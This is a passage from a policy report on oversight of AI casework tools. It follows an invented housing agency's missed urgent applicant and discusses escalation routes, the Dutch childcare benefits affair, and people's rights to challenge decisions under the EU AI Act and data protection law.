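They also warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement after the event. The ICO's toolkit partly addresses this by recommending a test plan that records the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. The agency might decide in advance that reviewers must catch at least 80% of dangerous omissions, which would be much more convincing than choosing the standard after seeing a result of 65%.

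#### Checking results for different groups

A good average can hide poor results for disabled people, older people or people of a particular ethnic group. The National Audit Office reports that an analysis DWP published in July 2025 showed its advances model referred too many people aged 45 and over, and too many non-UK nationals, for review. According to DWP's fairness assessment, the median payment took one day longer when staff approved a flagged request than when the system approved a request automatically. That could be too long for someone with no money for food, although DWP does not consider it an undue delay.

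Reliable estimates for small groups require larger samples than an organisation might expect. If 5% of applicants write in Portuguese, a random sample of 400 low-ranked files will include about 20 of theirs. Finding one urgent file among those 20 gives an estimate of 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 25%. To narrow that range, the agency would have to sample Portuguese applications at a much higher rate than others and weight the results accordingly.

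The Colorado trial had the same difficulty. Among children with below-average risk scores, teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children, and this gap largely disappeared when teams had the score. But only 170 of the 4,681 children were Black, and some of the groups that Grimon and Mills compared had as few as 23. The result is encouraging, but the size of the change is very uncertain.

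Seeded errors allow a more direct comparison, because the agency can give different reviewers the same file with a different name or gender, much as Rickman did with care records. The comparison still needs many files. With 60 seeded errors per group and a catch rate of about 65%, chance could easily produce a difference of up to 17 points between groups. With 350 per group, that figure falls to about seven points.

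### How much testing costs

If the housing agency's reviewers normally have half an hour per file, the 300-file seeded-error test would take 150 hours and the 400 low-ranked files another 200. Together that is about a third of the 1,000 hours a month that reviewers would spend on files at that pace. If reviewers normally have six minutes, the seeded-error test would take only 30 hours, but the low-ranked files would still need 200 because each one gets a full review. The randomised comparison uses files that staff would review anyway, so it mainly adds the time needed to reconsider decisions. The comparison of bands needs only an analyst and the logs.

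Langer and colleagues note that it is unclear how often an organisation should repeat such tests, and whether every software update or change of staff should prompt a new one. The agency could spread the low-ranked sample over a year, at about 33 files a month, and repeat the seeded-error test whenever the supplier changes the model. However, the agency should complete the initial sample of 400 before it relies on the ranking, because a year is a long time to wait for the first estimate.

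## Escalating errors and letting people challenge decisions

An audit sample, a seeded-error test or a phone call may show that the housing agency's tool has missed someone who needed help. Staff then have to help that person, find out whether the same mistake affects others, and decide whether to keep using the tool. If the agency assigns these tasks only after the first serious mistake, applicants will have to wait while it does so. The agency also needs a way for applicants to report mistakes themselves, because they know things about their own cases that staff may miss.

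### From one doubtful file to stopping the tool

The agency needs an escalation route that runs from the reviewer to a supervisor, then to the *system owner* (the manager responsible for how the tool works in practice), and finally to someone who can switch the tool off. No law sets deadlines for these internal steps, so the deadlines below are suggestions for the invented agency.

| Step | Trigger | Deadline | Record | Fallback |
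|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer pauses the file | The output conflicts with a document, or the reviewer can't tell why the tool flagged the file | At once | The output, the page and the doubt, in a sentence or two | No refusal or cut goes ahead, and urgent applicants get a room for the night |
| Supervisor decides the case without the output | A paused file | Same day if someone's health or safety is at risk, otherwise two working days | The decision, the reasons and the pages that support them | A supervisor from another team decides |
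| System owner looks for similar cases | One serious mistake, or three similar minor ones in a month | Starts the next working day and reports within five | The suspected cause, how many files staff searched and what they found | Reviewers read files of the affected kind without using the score |
| Named senior person decides whether to stop the tool | The search finds a pattern, reviewers fail a test, or the owner misses the deadline | One working day | The decision, the reasons and the conditions for restarting | A lottery and a keyword search for urgent cases |

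While a file is paused, the agency should not act against the person, but it should still be able to help them. If the doubt concerns someone who already receives a benefit, their payments should continue while staff check the file.

The supervisor works only from the source documents, to avoid being anchored by the tool's output. The system owner needs all of that output, including the version number and any draft letter, to find out what went wrong.

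If a reported problem isn't dealt with by the deadline, it should go automatically to the next person up. Otherwise a warning can go unread, and people may take a lack of messages as a sign that the tool is working well, as could have happened with the Home Office's inbox for reporting bad asylum summaries. The senior person should not be the one who bought the tool or whose savings target depends on it, and should have a deputy to cover holidays.

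### A missed urgent file

One morning, a hospital nurse phones the housing agency to say that the locked-out woman, whose file is still at position 3,200, was admitted overnight after going without insulin. The reviewer who answers opens the doctor's letter, sees that the AI summary left out its second page, and pauses the file. By noon, a supervisor has read the original documents and booked a room for the day the woman leaves hospital.

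The system owner then has to find out why the tool ranked her so low. A quick way is to correct one error at a time and rescore the file. Suppose that correcting the translation from "moved out" to "locked out" raises her score from 41 to 72, which would have put her in the top 2,000, while restoring only the missing page leaves her below the cut-off. The mistranslation is then the more likely cause of her low rank, although the missing page could still have misled a reviewer.

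Of the month's 10,000 applicants, 500 wrote in Portuguese, and 450 of their files are below the cut-off. Staff have to search the original applications, because the translations may contain the mistake they are looking for. Checking 450 files at six minutes each takes 45 hours, so three Portuguese speakers could finish in just over two days.

They find 36 urgent files, or 8%. At the 3.75% rate in the agency's random sample of low-ranked files, they would have found about 17. The ranking had put another 14 urgent Portuguese applications above the cut-off, so it caught 14 of 50, or 28%, compared with about 70% of urgent files overall.

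Staff should contact each of the 36 people as soon as they find that person's file, without waiting for the final count. The owner should check earlier months and other languages. The missing page needs a separate search because it could affect applicants in any language. Software can search the scans of all 8,000 low-ranked files for words such as "insulin" and "dialysis", and staff can read the matches.

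The senior person now has to choose what to stop. Replacing the whole tool with a lottery would cut the number of urgent files staff review each month from 700 to about 200. Stopping the score only for Portuguese applications avoids most of that loss, but somebody still has to read those applications. If reviewers made time by dropping 450 files just above the cut-off, and one in ten of those was urgent, the agency would miss 45 urgent files to find 36. It would do better to pay Portuguese speakers for about 50 hours a month to pick out the urgent applications.

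The senior person should record why the rest of the tool stayed in use and what conditions would allow staff to start using the score again for Portuguese applications. One condition might be that a corrected version identifies about 70% of the urgent applications in a new month's files.

A tool that selects people for benefit cuts needs a lower threshold for being shut down, because most claimants keep their payments while it is off.

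### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of childcare benefit fraud. The affair involved both a discriminatory risk model and much wider failures in how the authority enforced the rules. The government resigned over it in January 2021.

The tax authority began using the model in 2013 to score how likely applications were to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model used Dutch citizenship as a factor and gave higher scores to applicants without it. The model also changed as it learned from experience, without anyone programming those changes.

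In the Dutch childcare benefit scheme, a civil servant had to review by hand each case the model flagged, but wasn't told why the score was high, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). Without that information, a reviewer can't tell whether a flag reflects a problem with the paperwork or the applicant's nationality, and so can't report the nationality factor as a fault. The reviewer may also keep looking until they find a problem, and in this scheme a missing signature or a late payment of the parent's own contribution could lead to an accusation of fraud.

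An organisation that hides scores from its reviewers should still tell them what to check, and someone outside the review team should be able to see every factor the model uses.

#### Failures beyond the model

The tax authority's harshest practices began before the model was introduced. It had stopped benefits on suspicion since 2006, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Aandachtspunten bij het PwC-rapport memo-Palmen* (2022), a note for a finance committee of the Dutch lower house. Parents had to supply information while receiving no benefit, and many could no longer use childcare. According to Amnesty International, the authority also demanded large repayments immediately and refused to say which documents were missing. It was under pressure to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection.

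*Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of the Dutch House of Representatives' parliamentary inquiry, blamed the cabinet, parliament, the agencies and the courts. It found that flawed laws had erased the distinction between fraud and honest mistakes, and that administrative courts had failed to protect people. Amnesty International's report concentrates on the model but does not argue that the model caused all the harm.

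The model and the enforcement rules needed different remedies. Removing citizenship from the model would have made selection fairer, but the parents it selected could still have lost their benefits over a missing signature. Continuing payments during investigations would have prevented much of the hardship, but people without Dutch citizenship would still have been more likely to be investigated.

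#### A warning that nobody acted on

The best-known internal warning, a March 2017 memo by the lawyer Sandra Palmen, concerned enforcement. It stated that the tax authority had stopped benefits illegally and should compensate some 300 parents. That same month, the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ruled that the authority had broken the law on benefits. Officials discussed the memo but took no action, according to DutchNews' *Senior civil servants did see 'explosive' benefit scandal memo* (2021). The same article cites reporting by RTL Nieuws and Trouw that the most senior civil servants at the tax office and finance ministry attended a crisis meeting about the memo in June 2019.

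The public learned of the memo only in 2020, a few weeks before parliamentary hearings. The MP Renske Leijten said officials had "deliberately ignored and filed away" the warning signs (DutchNews, *Renske Leijten*, 2020). The memo contained most of what a good escalation needs, including a specific fault, an estimate of how many people it affected, and a remedy. But whether or not the neglect was deliberate, apparently nobody had to answer the memo by a particular date.

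The automatic deadlines in the housing agency's route would help with this, but only if the senior person is willing to act. An organisation that profits from its mistakes, or fears the cost of correcting them, may find reasons not to act. Staff and applicants therefore also need ways to report errors and challenge decisions outside the organisation.

### Telling the supplier and the authorities

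Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act sets out what the deployer of a high-risk system must do when something goes wrong. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 26*, the housing agency would have to:

- monitor the tool, following its instructions for use, and pass relevant information to the provider
- tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend the tool, if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights
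- tell the provider immediately about any serious incident, and then the importer or distributor and the authority.

A serious incident includes a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to someone's death, serious harm to their health, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The woman's hospital admission could well qualify, even though the tool harmed her only indirectly, by leading staff to leave her file unread.

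The agency decided to stop scoring Portuguese applications and keep scoring the rest, which may not satisfy the duty to suspend. Article 26(5) refers to suspending "the use of that system" and does not mention suspending part of it. Stopping all scoring would mean going back to the lottery. The agency should therefore give the authority its reasons for a partial suspension straight away, and not assume that the authority will accept them.

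Article 73 then requires the provider to report the incident to the authority. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, it must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within these limits:

- 15 days in most cases
- 10 days if someone has died
- two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

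The 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If the agency waits ten days before telling the software company, the company may have only five days left to report. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

If the agency can't reach the provider, it takes over the reporting duties. According to *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the law firm Freshfields' summary of the Commission's draft guidance, a provider counts as unreachable if it doesn't answer within 24 hours. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

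The provider must investigate the incident, and must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. The agency should therefore save the original translation, summary and score before anyone corrects the tool. It should also keep the tool's logs for as long as people can still complain or go to court, even if that is longer than the Act's six-month minimum.

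#### Which duties already apply

The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, but not every article that depends on them.

| Rule | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Safeguards for some solely automated decisions | Now |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Safeguards for solely automated decisions with significant effects | Now, since 5 February 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Monitoring, suspension, incident notices and telling people about the system | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
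| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers' reports of serious incidents | Formally since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanations of individual decisions | Formally since 2 August 2026 |

Articles 73 and 86 probably have little practical effect on casework tools yet. Both cover only high-risk systems, and the classification rules for Annex III systems do not apply until 2 December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). Until then, a provider could reasonably argue that it has no high-risk system to report on.

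Older tools may have longer to comply. The amended Article 111, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, ties the cut-off for systems already in use to the start of the high-risk rules. For Annex III systems, that appears to mean 2 December 2027, not the August 2026 date in the Commission's draft guidelines. A housing tool already in use by then might not have to comply until the 2030 deadline for public authorities, provided its design doesn't change significantly.

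The authorities are not fully ready either. The European Commission published a draft reporting form in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), but had not issued the final guidance when the Future of Privacy Forum wrote after the July changes. Only some member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact. An agency can still adopt the Act's procedure now and write the supplier's duty to respond into its contract.

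### Regulators, ombudsmen and courts

The UK has no AI Act, so a British agency has no equivalent duty to report AI incidents. But *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils by LOTI and Shoosmiths, points out that automated decisions must comply with data protection, equality and administrative law. An applicant can therefore complain about the decision or the delay without proving anything about the AI.

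A data protection regulator can investigate how an organisation used someone's data and whether it provided the required safeguards. It can order changes that also help other people, but it does not decide who needs a room.

An ombudsman investigates poor administration, including unreasonable delay, so someone whose file was ranked low can complain that nothing has happened. However, ombudsmen usually expect people to complain to the organisation first, and an investigation can take months.

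A court can overturn a public body's unlawful decision or order the body to make a decision. In urgent housing cases in England, a judge can also order a council to accommodate someone while the case continues. Judicial review is the strongest remedy for a woman without her insulin, but she would probably need a lawyer and would have to bring her claim promptly and normally within three months.

The EU's AI Act adds a route for complaints about the system itself. Anyone with grounds to think that an organisation has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 15*. The July amendments also require that authority to obtain documents from a provider or deployer when a body protecting fundamental rights needs them for its work. An equality body could use these documents to examine how a ranking treats Portuguese speakers,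 even if no single applicant has enough evidence to complain.

### What the affected person can ask for

When a UK organisation makes a solely automated decision with significant effects, *Article 22C Safeguards for automated decision-making* requires four safeguards. The person must be able to:

- receive information about the decision
- make representations about it
- obtain human intervention
- contest it.

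The information has to concern the person's own case. Under the ICO's draft *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the organisation must explain how it reached the decision and how the person can challenge it. The explanation should include the factors that contributed and whether profiling was involved. The law firm Slaughter and May emphasises that repeating a general privacy notice is not enough. The woman would learn nothing useful from "We use software to help prioritise applications", but she could spot the mistake at once if told "The software recorded that you had moved out of your home".

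Representations let her supply what the agency missed, such as a clearer copy of the doctor's letter. Human intervention means a person reviews the decision and can change it. The ICO distinguishes this from meaningful human involvement, which happens before a decision and can mean these rules don't apply to that decision. The new reviewer should have the original facts and any new evidence, and the organisation should record how they carried out the review. Spot checks don't satisfy this safeguard, because the affected person has the right to ask for the review.

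Contesting a decision will often involve all of this at once, so the agency could offer a single form or phone number. It must act without undue delay and within a month, with up to two more months for complex or multiple requests. A month is too long for someone without medicine, so the agency should apply the same-day deadline from its internal route.

Successful challenges should also feed into the route for escalating errors. The ICO suggests that frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system. A low number of reversals is less informative, because people who are ill, afraid or unaware of their rights may never challenge a decision.

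#### Rights in the EU

Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest a decision, but only if the decision was solely automated and based on a contract or explicit consent. The ICO, writing when these safeguards also applied in Britain, warned that they could not be token gestures. A public agency will usually rely on legislation instead of a contract or consent, and that legislation must provide suitable safeguards of its own.

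Article 86 of the AI Act is broader in one respect, because it can apply even when a member of staff made the decision. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, the person affected can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

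The accompanying recital is narrower than the article because it refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 171*. An agency could therefore argue that its reviewer gave the score little weight. The applicant would need the agency's records of what the reviewer read to test that argument.

Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the article will probably have limited practical effect, partly because it overlaps with the GDPR. Article 86 provides an explanation but no new decision, so the woman would still have to appeal or go to court to get a room.

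An explanation is also hard to use without the documents behind it. Lawyers for parents in the Dutch affair told Trouw and RTL Nieuws that the authorities still withheld underlying documents, even when parents expressly asked for them.

### The person who never gets a decision

Most of these rights start when a decision is made, but the locked-out woman has not received one. The table assumes that the tool is high-risk and that the relevant AI Act duties already apply.

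| | The tool refuses her | A reviewer refuses her, relying mainly on the tool | Her file stays near the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Article 22C safeguards | Apply | Apply if the reviewer was not meaningfully involved | Probably apply, but she may never hear of them |
| AI Act explanation, Article 86 | Applies | Applies | Doubtful, because the agency may say it has decided nothing |
| AI Act notice that the system is in use, Article 26(11) | Applies | Applies | Applies |

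A score that keeps a person's file unread is probably a decision under the ICO's broad definition. But an agency that doesn't think it has made a decision will not send that person an explanation or tell them how to object. They would have to discover the ranking themselves before they could argue that the safeguards applied. Ji (2026) similarly argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that a system's authority often begins before any final decision, for example when it turns a person's need into a predicted cost.

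Evidence from recruitment suggests that people often lack this information. The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* reports that some employers' privacy information was not specific or visible enough to tell candidates about automation. A&O Shearman's summary of the findings adds that employers did not consistently ensure candidates could challenge decisions. A rejected candidate at least knows the outcome, whereas the woman may think the agency is still considering her case.

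Article 26(11) will help from December 2027 by requiring deployers to tell people that a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. But it does not expressly require the agency to tell the woman that her rank is low or that nobody plans to read her file.

The housing agency could close much of this gap with a short message to everyone below the cut-off, in the language they used to apply:

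> Software has placed your application in our lower-priority group. We do not expect a member of staff to read it this month. If you have nowhere safe to sleep, or cannot get medicine you need, phone us and a person will look at your file today.

Some people will exaggerate to get a faster review, and others will not phone. But suppose 800 of the 8,000 people with low-ranked files phone, including 150 of the 300 whose cases are urgent. At ten minutes each, the calls would take about 133 hours. About 19% of the callers would have urgent cases, five times the rate among all low-ranked files. The Dutch inquiry also recommended giving people a right to personal contact with the government.

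A message still depends on the applicant reading it and being well enough to respond. UK law on policing offers a useful model for people who can't be expected to ask for a review. Under section 50C of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, an authority can withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but it must then reconsider the automated decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The housing agency could adopt a similar rule that someone reads every low-ranked application within a week, whether or not the applicant phones. Spending two minutes on each of the 8,000 would take about 267 hours a month. Two minutes is too short for a proper decision, but long enough for a Portuguese speaker to see that the woman wrote "locked out".
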